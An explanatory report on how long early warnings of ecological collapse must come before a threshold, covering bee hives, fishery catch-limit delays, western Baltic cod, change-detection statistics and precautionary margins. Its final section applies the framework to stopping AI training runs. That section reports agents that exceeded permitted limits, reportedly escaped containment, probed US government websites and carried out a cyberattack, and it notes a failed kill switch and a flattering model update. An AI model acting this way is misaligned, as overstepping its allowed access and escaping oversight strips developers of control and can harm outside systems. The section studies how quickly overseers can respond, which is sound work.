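Researchers at three universities in Italy and the Netherlands studied ten honey bee colonies whose outcomes they knew. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* uses data from these colonies, collected in northern Italy in 2018. Five had heavy infestations of the parasitic mite *Varroa destructor* and collapsed. The other five received treatment and survived. A healthy colony keeps its nest near 35 °C in summer, so the study tracked temperature, which a sensor in each hive recorded every 20 minutes.

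Variance and autocorrelation often increased over time, particularly in the infested hives, as theory predicts. But they also increased in hives that survived. The table gives the area under the ROC curve for each indicator (0.5 is chance).

| Indicator | Daily averages | 20-minute readings |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Average temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

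A falling average temperature was the best indicator, and using it does not depend on the theory of critical slowing down. Its score of 0.66 means that, given one failing colony and one healthy one, it would identify the failing colony about two times in three. This modest figure is uncertain because it comes from only ten hives.

A beekeeper could have done little with this alarm. The researchers chose the alarm level that best separated the colonies that collapsed from those that survived, then applied it to the same ten hives. With the 20-minute readings, the alarm sounded in every hive, and the median date was 20 September for the colonies that collapsed and 23 September for those that survived. With daily averages, it sounded in all five surviving colonies but in only three of the five that collapsed.

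One explanation is that bees let the hive cool in autumn whether or not the colony is in trouble. Temperature is also an imperfect measure of a colony's strength, and in some hives it stayed stable while the number of bees fell. Short records are a third problem. In the study's simulations, significant signals took about 1,600 days to appear, while a mite infestation can destroy a colony within one or two years. One-year records gave no lasting signal, no matter how often the simulated sensor took a reading.

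The study does not give a lead time because nobody recorded exactly when each colony died. It suggests that an imperfect alert a month ahead might still be worthwhile if the beekeeper can take preventive action. If treatment is cheap, though, the beekeeper could treat every hive.

### Warnings found in retrospect

Some past collapses seem to have given much longer warnings. In the Baltic, the distribution of *Pseudocalanus* across sampling stations began to look fragmented six or seven years before the shift. A plausible reason, according to Lindegren and colleagues, is that falling salinity and oxygen had shrunk and divided the deep water where the species breeds. They also warn that the signal may be a false alarm caused by natural variation.

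Nobody could have used that signal at the time. The samples existed in the early 1980s, but ecologists didn't propose spatial correlation as a warning of regime shifts until decades later, and the shiftogram dates from 2011. The researchers also knew which year to look at and which species had changed, whereas a Baltic scientist in 1982 would have had to choose among many species and statistics without knowing that a shift was coming.

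Falling body size is another apparent warning. *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse* notes that average size has fallen before large collapses in harvested stocks. We would expect this if larger animals breed more successfully, because a population of smaller ones would then grow more slowly and recover less well from further losses. Size is sometimes easier to measure than abundance. A whaling company, for example, could measure every whale it landed without knowing how many remained in the sea.

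A whaler who noticed that the whales being caught were getting smaller would not have known that a collapse was coming. The fleet might have moved to waters with younger whales, switched to a smaller species, or already taken most of the largest whales from a stock that could sustain continued whaling. A researcher with the whole record can see that the whales kept getting smaller until the stock collapsed. Choosing records that end in collapse also makes shrinking size look like a more reliable warning than it was.

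The best test would be a forecast published before the outcome was known. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* still lists this kind of validation as a critical challenge for the field in 2026. Edmondson and his colleagues made such a forecast for Lake Washington in the 1950s, decades before ecologists began to use variance and autocorrelation as warnings. They based it on their knowledge that sewage was entering the lake and of how phosphorus affects algae.

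## How long do managers take to act on a warning?

Fisheries ministers can lower a catch limit at a single meeting. In principle, this makes fishing one of the fastest drivers to control, so any long delay in cutting it must come mostly from people. In *How long can fisheries management delay action*, Brown, Fulton and colleagues (2012) searched published studies and official reports for cases in which managers had delayed a change that scientists recommended. Their list gives examples and does not cover every fishery.

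| Fishery | Delay | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Sharks and rays, North Sea | 2 years | Scientists assessed the stocks every two years |
| Australian federal fisheries | 3–5 years | Required cycle of strategic assessments |
| Herring, North Sea | 5 years | Not stated |
| Whales | 5 years | Fixed interval between reviews |
| Orange roughy, south-east Australia | 5–7 years | Long debate over uncertain biology |
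| Cod, North Sea | 8 years, continuing in 2009 | Not stated |
| Minke whale, North Pacific | 12 years | Scientific uncertainty prolonged work on a management scheme |
| Lake IJsselmeer, Netherlands | 15–25 years, continuing in 2008 | Managers wanted to spare fishers short-term losses |

The shortest delay occurs when scientists assess a stock only every two years, because they may not report a decline between assessments. The longest comes from choosing to protect fishers' profits. A delay of intermediate length can also be too long. By the time Australian managers adopted the recommended limits for orange roughy, a slow-growing deep-sea fish, several stocks had already collapsed.

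A published correction changes the meaning of the two whale entries. Commercial catch limits were zero throughout the 12 years, and simulations had shown that the five-year interval between reviews was adequate. A delay in deciding uses up lead time only while the pressure on the ecosystem continues, and with catch limits at zero, the burden of waiting fell on the whalers.

In the Wisconsin fishery model, cutting angling 10 years into the shift could still prevent a lasting change. If the warning came on the first day of the shift, most of the delays in the table would fit within those 10 years. The delay for North Sea cod would leave two years at most. The delay at Lake IJsselmeer would be too long, and it also exceeds the 10 years that Contamin and Ellison assumed for their slowest lake managers.

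### A model of a declining stock

Brown and colleagues then simulated a fish stock to find out how much delay it could withstand while its environment was changing. They used the Schaefer model, a standard equation for a harvested population:

B(t) = B(t−1) + r × B(t−1) × (1 − B(t−1)/K) − H

B is the biomass, or total weight of fish, K is the largest biomass the environment can support, H is the year's catch, and r is the growth rate of a small population. The stock grows fastest at half of K, where it adds rK/4 a year. That growth is the maximum sustainable yield, the largest annual catch the stock can replace indefinitely. With K at 20 and r at 0.5, the yield is 2.5 units a year from a stock of 10.

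Every simulated stock began at this level. The growth rate then varied randomly from year to year, while its average fell by half, stayed the same or rose by half over 50 years. Simulated scientists estimated the biomass each year, with some error, and recommended a catch. They advised no fishing if the estimate was below 20 percent of K, the full 2.5 units if it was above 50 percent, and a proportionate amount in between. They calculated the 2.5 units from the original growth rate because real assessments commonly assume a constant environment.

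In the main version of the model, managers accepted every recommended increase in catch at once, but made a cut only after the recommendation had stayed below the current catch for a set number of consecutive years, from 0 to 15. Managers of Canada's Atlantic groundfish at one time showed a similar asymmetry, making only half of each recommended cut but the whole of each recommended increase.

A nominal delay of 10 years can last much longer, because a single high estimate restarts the count. Suppose the stock is 14 percent below the level at which the catch should start to fall. With the model's usual measurement error, about one estimate in five would still come out above that level. If the stock stayed there, the chance of ten low estimates in a row would be less than one in ten.

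The equation shows why a short delay does little harm but a long one does a lot. The table follows a stock whose growth rate falls steadily by half over 50 years while the catch stays at 2.5, with no random variation or measurement error.

| Years of unchanged catch | Stock (start = 100) | Cut that the rule then recommends |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 96 | 6% |
| 10 | 86 | 24% |
| 15 | 64 | 60% |
| 20 | 11 | 100% |

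The stock collapses the following year. At first the catch exceeds the stock's growth by only 1 percent, but the gap widens every year, and a stock well below half of K grows less.

Brown and colleagues ran the full model 5,000 times for each length of delay and counted a stock as collapsed when it fell below 5 percent of K. When growth was declining, delays of more than five years increased the probability of collapse. Shorter delays barely changed the total catch over 50 years, but a 15-year delay reduced it by 40 percent on average. When growth was rising, even a 15-year delay reduced the catch by only 5 percent. Longer delays also made catches more erratic, because managers made a few very large cuts instead of many small ones.

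In another version, managers delayed increases as well as cuts, and the overall risk was lower. With declining growth, the probability of collapse dipped for delays of 8 to 11 years, because managers who were slow to raise the catch gave the stock time to recover. Few real fisheries are likely to benefit from this, because a delay in both directions usually comes from gaps between assessments, which are shorter than eight years.

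### Which species suffer most from delay

In an earlier study, *Delay in fishery management*, Shertzer and Prager (2007) simulated the effects of delay on a fish stock already in trouble. They found that the longer managers waited, the larger the catch reductions had to be and the more years they had to last. Prompt action led to quicker recoveries and a larger total catch.

Delay caused collapse most often under two conditions. One was depensation, in which a population breeds less successfully once it is small, for example because fish have trouble finding mates. The other was three problems occurring together. Fish became easier to catch as their numbers fell, scientists did not know this, and boats also took young fish. If the last fish gather in dense schools, boats can keep filling their nets, and an assessment based on catch per boat will overestimate the stock.

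Brown and colleagues cite Shertzer and Prager for the common view that slow-growing species are more likely to collapse when managers are slow to curb fishing. Their own model gave the opposite result, probably mainly because the two studies dealt with stocks in different conditions.

A well-managed stock that grows quickly supports a large catch, a quarter of the stock every year in the example above. A stock that grows a tenth as fast supports a tenth of that catch. If both growth rates fall by the same proportion and both catches stay unchanged for 15 years, the fast-growing stock loses 36 percent of its biomass and the slow-growing one about 3 percent. For a depleted stock, however, the speed of rebuilding matters most. Without any fishing, the fast-growing stock would recover from 20 percent of K to 50 percent in about 3 years, while the slow-growing one would need about 28.

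The results also depend on whether time is measured in years or generations. Fast-growing and slow-growing species gave similar results when Brown and colleagues ran the model for the same number of generations instead of the same number of years. But committees work in calendar years, and a five-year delay spans far more generations of sardines than of orange roughy. Managers therefore have the least time to act when a productive stock's growth has begun to fall, even if the stock still looks healthy, and the most to lose from delay when a slow-growing stock is already depleted.

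### Fishing less to make up for the delay

If managers can't act faster, they can allow a smaller catch from the start. Brown and colleagues calculated how much catch a fishery would have to give up to keep the probability of collapse at 5 percent. For delays under five years, the loss was less than 5 percent of the catch over 50 years. For longer delays, it was about 15 percent when growth was declining and 5 to 10 percent when growth was steady or rising.

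Lowering the maximum catch was the most effective way to do this. In the example without random variation, average growth falls each year by 1 percent of its starting value, so a maximum that is 15 percent lower stays within what the stock can replace for the first 15 years, whether or not anybody notices the decline. Raising the biomass at which cuts begin worked well only if the scientists' estimates were accurate. Changing the level at which fishing stops made little difference, except that removing it altogether raised the risk.

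When the simulated scientists updated the growth rate every year using data from the previous five years, declining stocks needed a smaller reduction in catch, but long delays still meant giving up about 10 percent of the catch. When growth was rising, the updates raised the maximum catch and left less protection against delay.

Giving up 15 percent is a large loss, but it is smaller than the 40 percent lost to an uncorrected delay of 15 years. Acting promptly would avoid both losses. The calculation assumes that fishers obey the limit and that it is low enough to restrain them, and neither is certain in a real fishery.

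### Cod in the western Baltic

The western Baltic cod fishery had yearly scientific advice and catch limits when it passed its tipping point in the early 2000s. The advice comes from the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), and the European Union's fisheries ministers set the limits. *Tipping point realized in cod fishery* found that ministers constantly set the limits higher than the scientists advised.

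*Explanations on the ICES Advice for 2024*, from Germany's Thünen Institute, also dates the overfishing to the early 2000s. The cod were producing fewer young, and nobody reduced fishing to match. Politicians failed to adjust the management plan in force from 2007 to 2016 despite several warnings, mainly because the European Parliament and the Council of Ministers disagreed about which of them was in charge of adjusting it.

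In 2015 the stock produced only a tenth of its average number of young. The following spring, ICES advised a commercial catch of 917 tonnes, down 89 percent from 8,400 tonnes the year before, according to the campaign group CCB's *Western cod stock crisis* (2016). Policymakers then reduced the commercial catch drastically and brought anglers into the recovery effort. Counting from the early 2000s, the decision had taken around 15 years, the longest delay in Brown and colleagues' model. The size of the advised cut fits Shertzer and Prager's finding that delay makes the eventual reductions larger.

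The scientists' figures were part of the problem. After 2014, new data changed the official assessment of the stock from above its critical level to too small to reproduce properly. Some forecasts made since 2013 were more than 60 percent too high. Ministers who had followed the advice exactly might still have allowed too much fishing in some years.

Fishers also generally landed far less than the limits allowed, so a small cut would have had no effect on the cod. If a limit is 20 percent above what the boats land, ministers have to lower it by 17 percent before it restrains anyone. The commercial limit does not cover anglers, who in recent years have at times taken half of the catch or more.

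When the cuts came, they did not bring the cod back. Fishing pressure from 2016 to 2018 was the lowest on record, yet the spawning stock did not grow. By then there were so few young fish that even this pressure was high relative to their number, and warming made recovery harder. Catches had fallen to less than a tenth of their late-1990s level, and the number of fishing boats had halved. The Thünen Institute judges that fishing now has almost no influence on the stock.

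Ministers closed the directed cod fishery in 2022 and left a by-catch quota of 489 tonnes for boats fishing for other species. This was less than the 943 tonnes that ICES's *Cod (Gadus morhua) in subdivisions 22-24, western Baltic stock (western Baltic Sea)* gives as the maximum advised for 2023, though anglers' catches came on top of the quota. The limit for 2025 again exceeded the advice. Scientists advised 24 tonnes, but ministers allowed 266 to avoid restricting the flatfish fishery, as Seas At Risk's *NGOs to EU decision makers* explains. FishSec's *Overview -ICES advice on Baltic Sea fishing opportunities* (2025) reports advice of zero catch for 2026 and 2027.

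In August 2026 the European Commission proposed cutting the by-catch limit for Baltic cod by 88 percent, according to The Brussels Times' *Baltic cod faces 88% by-catch cut under stricter EU fishing rules* (2026). Ministers rejected the cut in October, and Nasz Dziennik's *UE* (2026) names Poland as an opponent. EUbusiness' *EU Council reaches agreement on 2027 fishing quotas for Baltic Sea* (2026) confirms that the limit stays at its 2026 level and the ban on recreational cod fishing continues.

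This latest refusal is easier to defend than the earlier ones. If fishing now has little influence on the cod, a stricter by-catch limit would probably help them only slightly and could keep flatfish boats in port. Between 2007 and 2015, by contrast, the stock could still produce far more young.

### Recognition, decision, implementation and response

Delays of this kind are common well beyond fisheries. *Time lags in environmental governance* (Hocherman, Trop and Ghermandi, 2025) reviews 101 publications on such delays. It distinguishes the time society takes to respond to a problem, the time taken to implement the response, and the time the ecosystem takes to react. The first includes both recognising the problem and deciding what to do, which are useful to separate.

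Recognition can be slow even when the first evidence is good. Scientists discovered acid rain in North America in 1963, and Congress passed the Clean Air Act Amendments that addressed it in 1990, 27 years later. A national programme studied the problem during the 1980s while a decision was pending. Sometimes the public can't see the evidence. Manufacturers of PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals, found signs of harm in the late 1960s and early 1970s. The review puts the gap between that evidence and drinking water guidelines at 60 years.

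A decision can take years after everyone accepts that there is a problem. European governments spent six years preparing the Marine Strategy Framework Directive and seven preparing the Baltic Sea Action Plan. United Nations figures in the review combine recognition and decision, covering the time from the first scientific publication to global action. This took 13 years for the ozone layer, the fastest case, and 55 to 58 years for mercury, the pesticide DDT and the industrial chemicals called PCBs. Global agreement is harder to reach than a catch limit, so these figures are a poor guide to how quickly a single regulator could act.

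Hocherman and colleagues leave implementation for later work and mention only one example, in which an exemption spared American strawberry growers the disruption of phasing out methyl bromide, a pesticide, under the treaty that protects the ozone layer. At Lake Washington, the sewer work itself was slow.

After managers act, the ecosystem can take years to respond. Blöcker and colleagues studied six North Sea fish stocks after European governments had reduced fishing. Changes in the spawning stock lagged changes in fishing by about three years for plaice, four for saithe and five for cod. Plaice and hake rose to record levels, while cod did not recover. Fields can still be gaining butterflies 25 years after farmers convert them to organic methods, and phosphorus stored in soil can take far longer to run down.

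In the rule L ≥ R + T/2 + S, R includes the time for recognition and decision, and T includes the time for implementation. The time a stock needs to rebuild is recovery time and does not count towards S.

The rule gives the same result whichever date we choose as the point when a warning becomes usable. Suppose scientists find the first evidence 20 years before a threshold but take 8 years to convince officials. We can count this as a 20-year lead time and include the 8 years of recognition in R, or count it as a 12-year lead time and leave them out, and either way 12 years remain for everything else.

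However, R and S are less independent than the rule suggests, because a stored pollutant keeps accumulating while officials deliberate. One study in the review estimated that every five-year delay in reducing mercury emissions makes the eventual policy 14 percent less effective.

### Why managers wait

A manager who orders a cut in catch imposes a certain loss this year for an uncertain gain later. In *The cost of management delay*, Mangin, Cisneros-Mata and colleagues (2018) observe that limits on an overfished stock usually bring short-term losses, which helps to explain why fishers resist them. A fisher who has to sell the boat two years into a recovery plan will not benefit from larger catches in the tenth year.

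Managers also have scientific reasons to hesitate. In the earlier example of 2,000 lakes, most alarms were false, so a manager who acted on all of them would usually have imposed a needless restriction. Shertzer and Prager also describe managers who hope that one good year of breeding will make action unnecessary. That hope can look reasonable at the time. The western Baltic cod born in 2016, the year after the collapse, at first appeared to be a stronger generation but contributed less to the recovery than scientists expected.

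Managers can face these pressures even when the law requires them to act. U.S. law requires managers to rebuild depleted fish stocks, but *An Evaluation of Rebuilding Policies for U.S. Fisheries* describes mixed results. It gives two proposed explanations: scientific uncertainty, and managers who were unable or unwilling to restrict fishing early.

Waiting is useful if better information is coming, but in a declining fishery the required cut grows in the meantime. In the worked example, a manager who finds a 6 percent cut too painful in year 5 faces one of 24 percent in year 10 and 60 percent in year 15. The political difficulty that caused the first delay grows with the size of the cut, which gives the manager a stronger reason to delay again.

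Mangin and colleagues modeled 28 Mexican fisheries that together land about 60 percent of the country's catch. They estimated that delaying a comprehensive reform by five years would reduce average profits over a 20-year period by 51 million dollars a year. Part of that loss arises because the delayed reform has 14 years to raise profits instead of 19. The model assumes perfect information and full compliance, so the gains from a real reform could be smaller.

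North Sea herring show how much managers' response can matter. *Comparison of two periods of North Sea herring stock management* (Simmonds, 2007) compares 1970 with 1995. In both years the spawning stock was down to about 400,000 tonnes, half the agreed safe minimum, and boats were taking an unsustainable 600,000 tonnes a year. Management failed in the first period and succeeded in the second. The size of the stock and of the catch cannot explain the different outcomes, although conditions at sea may also have differed.

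## What can managers do when the warning is too short?

Managers who cannot get an earlier warning can agree on their response in advance, so that they act sooner when the warning comes. They can also act as soon as an indicator reaches a set level, without waiting years for a clear trend, or keep far enough from the threshold that they depend less on any warning. With each of these remedies, people give something up, usually catches or income, because of a danger that may not exist.

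### The American rule for overfished stocks

Since 1996, US law has required managers to rebuild any federally managed fish stock that falls below a set size, often half of the target. The target is the biomass that produces the maximum sustainable yield. According to the National Academies' *Review of Federally Implemented Rebuilding Plans*, the regional fishery council has two years to develop a rebuilding plan once the government declares a stock overfished. If the stock could reach the target within ten years without any fishing, the plan may take no longer than ten years. For a slower stock, the limit is the shortest time in which it could recover, plus one generation.

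The law lets a council choose how to cut the catch but requires it to act. This requirement shortens the decision delay, which lasted around 15 years for western Baltic cod, but it does not reduce system inertia. The simulated lake managers who responded rapidly to farm phosphorus had no decision delay, and they still needed 35 years of warning.

The trigger also comes late. In the last section's example of a stock whose growth rate halves over 50 years, biomass falls below half its starting level in year 17 and the stock collapses in year 21. A council that used its full two years would act in year 19, when little more than a quarter of the starting biomass is left.

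Fixed deadlines can also give a more depleted fish stock weaker protection. The National Academies describe a stock with a generation time of 18 years that has fallen to 12 percent of its target. It can barely meet a ten-year rebuilding deadline without fishing, so the council has to close the fishery. At 10 percent of the target, the stock can no longer meet that deadline, so the limit rises to more than 28 years and boats may fish at up to 80 percent of the rate that gives the maximum sustainable yield.

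### What the rebuilding plans achieved

A depleted stock may recover without a rebuilding plan, so a recovery after a plan begins does not show that the plan caused it. Frank and Oremus (2025), in *Regulating Biological Resources*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), therefore compared US stocks with stocks in the European Union, which had comparable fisheries but adopted no similar requirement until 2013. They used data from 1990 to 2016 on 49 US stocks that fell below the American threshold and entered rebuilding, and on European stocks that fell below an equivalent limit. The two groups had followed similar paths before they fell below these limits.

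Six to ten years after crossing the threshold, the US stocks had on average 52 percent more biomass than if they had followed the European pattern. In the first five years, the difference was about 10 percent, too small to distinguish from chance.

Frank and Oremus also compared US stocks before and after the law changed. Stocks that crossed the threshold before 1989 lost a further 45 percent of their biomass over the next five to ten years, while those that crossed it after 1995 gained 98 percent. Fishing technology, markets and the climate also changed between the two periods, so the European comparison is probably the better evidence.

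The law seems to have sped up the response, though not immediately. Until about 2000, catches showed no consistent drop when a stock crossed the threshold. From then on, they fell by 30 to 60 percent, on average, between the year before the crossing and the year after. Some of that drop may have happened because fish were scarcer.

Recovery required smaller catches, especially under long plans. For stocks with plans of more than ten years, the catch was 63 percent lower six to ten years after the crossing. Once managers declared a stock rebuilt, its catch rose by about 37 percent in the first year. Frank and Oremus used three methods to estimate the revenue each rebuilt stock would have produced without a plan, and they discounted later revenue. Under each method, at least 69 percent of the stocks produced more revenue with a plan than without one. The calculation covers only stocks that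 recovered and doesn't subtract the cost of fishing, so it doesn't measure the policy's overall return.

### How quickest detection works

A manager who waits for a rising trend needs many measurements to confirm it. Quickest detection is the branch of statistics concerned with raising an alarm as soon as possible for a given rate of false alarms. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) traces it to factory quality control. Walter Shewhart's control chart signals an alarm when a single measurement falls outside set limits. It ignores earlier measurements, so it is slow to detect a small change. E. S. Page proposed adding up the evidence from successive measurements, a method called CUSUM (cumulative sum).

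Each measurement gets a score, ℓ, which is the logarithm of how much more probable that measurement would be after the change than before it. The running total W is then

W(n) = max(0, W(n−1) + ℓ(n))

The alarm sounds when W reaches a chosen level. Ordinary measurements have negative scores on average, so the total stays near zero until something changes.

Suppose a manager wants to detect a rise of one standard deviation in an indicator. Each measurement's score is then its distance above normal, in standard deviations, minus 0.5. Six measurements that are 0.2, 1.1, 1.6, 0.9, 1.8 and 1.3 standard deviations above normal take the total to 0, 0.6, 1.7, 2.1, 3.4 and 4.2. With an alarm level of 4, the alarm sounds at the sixth measurement, although no measurement reached two standard deviations above normal.

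Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, give a formula for the shortest average delay that any method can achieve when false alarms are rare:

delay ≈ |log α| / D

Here α is the rate of false alarms per measurement, and D measures how different the data look after the change. If the average rises by μ standard deviations, D is μ²/2. The table shows the delay, in measurements, calculated from this formula.

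| Rise in the indicator | One false alarm per 100 measurements | One per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 9 | 14 |
| Half a standard deviation | 37 | 55 |

By this formula, making false alarms ten times rarer lengthens the delay by half, and halving the size of the change quadruples it. But the formula is accurate only when false alarms are extremely rare, and it overestimates the delay at the rates in the table. A closer approximation for CUSUM gives delays at those rates of about 6 and 10 measurements for the larger rise, and about 15 and 31 for the smaller one. So a manager who takes one measurement a year could still wait six to ten years for an alarm about the larger rise.

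Xie and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a rise of only a tenth of a standard deviation, which begins at measurement 500. With an alarm level of 2, CUSUM detected the rise 60 measurements later. A level of 1 would have detected it sooner but would also have set off a false alarm at measurement 112.

In the basic theory, CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case delay when there is one abrupt change, measurements are independent, and the manager knows what the data look like before and after the change. A lake approaching a threshold does not meet these assumptions, because it changes gradually and successive measurements become more alike as recovery slows. An alarm also does not identify the cause of a change, which could be the weather. Wilkinson and colleagues reduced this problem in the Michigan lakes by using quickest detection to compare the indicators in fertilised lakes with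 those in an untouched one.

### Keeping a permanent margin

Managers need less warning if they never let the driver get close to the threshold. The rule from the first section gives a rough size for the margin. If the driver could start growing by g a year, and managers respond when it passes a set level, the distance from that level to the threshold should be at least

g × (R + T/2 + S)

Suppose phosphorus could rise each year by 1 percent of its threshold level. The first section's example programme needs 7 years of warning, or 27 with long system inertia, so its margin below the threshold would have to be 7 or 27 percent. Managers would monitor the driver itself, which is often easier to measure than a change in variance. However, they have to estimate the threshold, and if their estimate is too high, the margin may offer no protection.

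A fishery can keep a margin and lose fairly little of its long-run catch. Managers in the US Mid-Atlantic region set fishing at 75 percent of the rate that gives the maximum sustainable yield, as Frank and Oremus describe. In the Schaefer model from the last section, this eventually produces a stock 25 percent larger and a catch only about 6 percent smaller than fishing at the full rate would. The catch drops by a quarter at first and recovers only as the stock grows. In the American data, stocks with larger margins between the catch limit and the maximum sustainable yield tended to recover better, although this is only a correlation.

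Where the trade-off is shallowest, managers may not need to know the exact threshold. In *Identifying Thresholds for Ecosystem-Based Management*, Samhouri, Levin and Ainsworth (2010) look for the level of pressure at which a small reduction greatly improves the ecosystem. Managers could use that level as a limit even if exceeding it would not cause a collapse.

In *Scientists develop method to warn of toxic algae blooms before they develop* (2016), Michael Pace, whose team stopped a bloom by acting on a warning, said it would be better to prevent blooms by reducing nutrients from the start.

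### When an uncertain warning is worth acting on

Let action cost C, let collapse cost B, and let p be the probability of collapse if nobody acts. Action prevents the collapse with probability e. A manager who does nothing faces an expected cost of pB. One who acts pays C and still faces a collapse with probability p(1 − e), so acting is cheaper when

C + p(1 − e)B < pB

which simplifies to

**p > C/(eB)**

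Suppose collapse would cause ten times as much loss as acting to prevent it. If action works 80 percent of the time, it is worth taking when the probability of collapse exceeds 12.5 percent. If it works only 20 percent of the time, the probability has to exceed 50 percent. If it works less than 10 percent of the time, it is never worth taking, even when collapse is otherwise certain.

A late warning usually comes with better evidence but a smaller chance that action will work. Suppose acting costs 1 and a collapse would cost 10. At a 15 percent probability of collapse, action would work 80 percent of the time and prevent an expected loss of 1.2, which is more than it costs. If the manager waits until the probability reaches 40 percent, action will work only 20 percent of the time. It will then prevent an expected loss of 0.8, which is less than it costs.

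Waiting can still be the right choice if the manager learns soon enough whether a collapse is coming. Suppose that in the same example a year's delay would reveal this for certain. The manager would then act only in the 15 percent of cases that need it. Waiting would be better than acting at once as long as action a year later still worked at least 23 percent of the time. This favours waiting on fast drivers such as angling and acting early on slow ones such as shoreline habitat.

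The same calculation shows that a warning can be useful even if it is usually wrong. In the earlier example of 2,000 lakes, 39 percent of alarms from the likelihood method and 21 percent of those from the variance trend were correct. Both figures exceed the 12.5 percent needed to justify an effective response but fall short of the 50 percent needed to justify one that seldom works.

### Needless closures and lost trust

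Critics of early triggers say managers will close fisheries that would have recovered by themselves. Some fishers will lose income unnecessarily, and people may not believe the next warning. Du Plessis and colleagues include this loss of credibility among the harms of a false alarm. They also cite an argument that the precautionary principle, which favours action before the evidence is complete, can damage scientific credibility when people apply it to climate tipping points.

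If every false alarm in the cost example adds a further loss of 1 in trust, the bar for an effective response rises from 12.5 to about 22 percent. The variance trend, at 21 percent, no longer meets it, but the likelihood method still does. Distrust can also make the response less effective. Many New England fishers do not trust fisheries management, according to Frank and Oremus, and the region exceeded its catch limits most often. Three quarters of those cases involved depleted or rebuilding stocks.

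The American results weaken part of the objection. The comparison stocks, which had no plan, generally did not recover within ten years, so most of the closures were probably needed. But under two of the three methods, about 31 percent of the rebuilt stocks earned less than they would have without a plan, so the people who fished those stocks had a reasonable complaint.

Managers can make a false alarm less harmful by starting with a small response. The National Academies point out that a rule that reduces fishing gradually as a stock shrinks can rebuild many stocks without a formal plan. It also avoids sudden jumps between closing a fishery and leaving it almost unrestricted.

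Managers can also agree on the trigger before anyone knows who will lose by it. Kruger National Park in South Africa uses "thresholds of potential concern", which are upper and lower levels for ecological indicators. Researchers, managers and local people help to set these levels. Crossing one leads to action or further investigation, and the park revises the levels as it learns. Roux, Kingsford and Cockburn (2025), in *Strategic Adaptive Management for Transparency, Accountability and Learning*, credit the openness of the wider planning process with producing a legitimate outcome in a bitter dispute over elephants, although the parties still disagreed about values. All three have worked with the approach, and they had no similar park without it for comparison, so their account is weaker evidence than the fisheries study.

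### Why small or late changes can be rational

Changing a policy has costs, such as negotiations, public meetings and disruption for fish processors. *Optimal management of a stochastically varying population when policy adjustment is costly* (Boettiger, Bode and colleagues, 2015) calculates how these costs alter the best yearly catch quota for a fish stock that varies at random. If changes are free, the best quota follows every rise and fall of the stock and drops to zero in poor years.

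When changing a quota is costly, the best way to adjust it depends on how the cost varies with the size of the change. If the cost is proportional to the size, managers should often leave the quota alone for a while and then adjust it in a burst. If large changes are disproportionately expensive, they should adjust it part of the way each year and take several years to catch up. If every change costs the same, they should ignore small variations and make large changes when they do act, sometimes larger than they would if changes were free.

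Real quotas often stay fixed for long periods. The estimated stock of western Atlantic bluefin tuna fell by 53 percent between 1982 and 1991 while its quota stayed the same. Many nations negotiate that quota, so each change may have been hard to arrange. A preset rule could make changes easier, because the parties would negotiate the formula once instead of every cut.

The calculation does not show that the tuna managers were right to wait, because the model has no threshold beyond which the stock stays depleted. Boettiger and colleagues state that it cannot assess the risk of collapse. Where such a threshold exists, each year of delay also reduces the chance that action will work. In their results, changing how often and how sharply managers adjust the quota also alters the variance and autocorrelation of the stock. Because these are warning indicators, a new policy can produce a false warning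 or hide a real one.

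## How quickly can an AI developer stop a training run or withdraw a model?

An AI developer can stop a computation within minutes, because it runs on machines that the developer owns or rents. A lake manager has less control when the phosphorus entering the lake comes from other people's fields. But people must first notice a problem and agree to act, which can take far longer than stopping the computation. The developer also can't take back a model once outsiders have a copy.

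A training run is the computation, often lasting weeks or months, in which a model learns from data. The model's weights are the numbers it has learned, and anyone with a copy of them and suitable computers can run the model. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights that the developer saves during training and can return to. Internal use is use of a model by the developer's own staff and software, often before its release. Deployment makes the model available to customers.

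### From noticing a problem to ending it

In every halt, people notice a problem, judge how serious it is, decide what to do and carry out the decision, and then the action takes effect. The first three steps make up the decision delay, R. The time taken to carry out the decision is the phase-out time, T, and any harm that continues afterwards is system inertia, S.

On 20 September 2026, an agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, went beyond its permitted limits during an OpenAI training run. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, according to *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练* (吴, 2026), a report from the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV. Staff began their review three minutes later and ended the run after two and a half hours. Most of the lag therefore came after the alarm, while people assessed the problem, decided what to do and stopped the run. A kill switch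 also failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), which may have added to the delay.

A lag of two and a half hours would be very short for a fishery, where the shortest delay that Brown and colleagues listed was two years. But software acts much faster than fish breed. An agent that took one step every 10 seconds would take 900 steps in that time, so a lag that is short for a fishery may still be long for an AI system.

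OpenAI paused training of its latest models five days after it ended the single run. On 25 September it disclosed separate incidents from the summer, in which its agents had acted in unexpected ways while searching government websites. It paused training within hours, Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

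### Pausing a run and returning to a checkpoint

Pausing a training run loses little of the work already done. A developer that saves a checkpoint every hour has to repeat at most an hour of training when it resumes. Idle machines can cost more than the lost work. For example, if a developer had 100,000 processors that each cost $2 an hour even when idle, a pause would waste $4.8 million a day. The developer can usually avoid this waste by moving the processors to other jobs, but the pause then frees computing power for other AI work.

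Returning to an earlier checkpoint loses more training when people notice a problem late. If a model has been developing an unwanted behavior for eight weeks, the last checkpoint without it is eight weeks old, and going back discards everything the model has learned since. Shertzer and Prager found a similar pattern in fisheries, where longer delays required larger cuts in fishing.

Pausing a run therefore resembles tightening a catch limit or shutting an industrial pipe, in that R can be long or short but T is close to zero. The developer still has to decide when to restart, and fixing whatever caused the pause may take weeks.

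On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was pausing some training while it strengthened its safeguards, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). Condon dates the company's first halt to July, so some of the pause may have begun weeks before the announcement. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes planned improvements to monitoring, alignment (getting models to behave as people intend) and the security of research environments, and these improvements all take longer than stopping a computation.

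### Withdrawing a flattering update to GPT-4o

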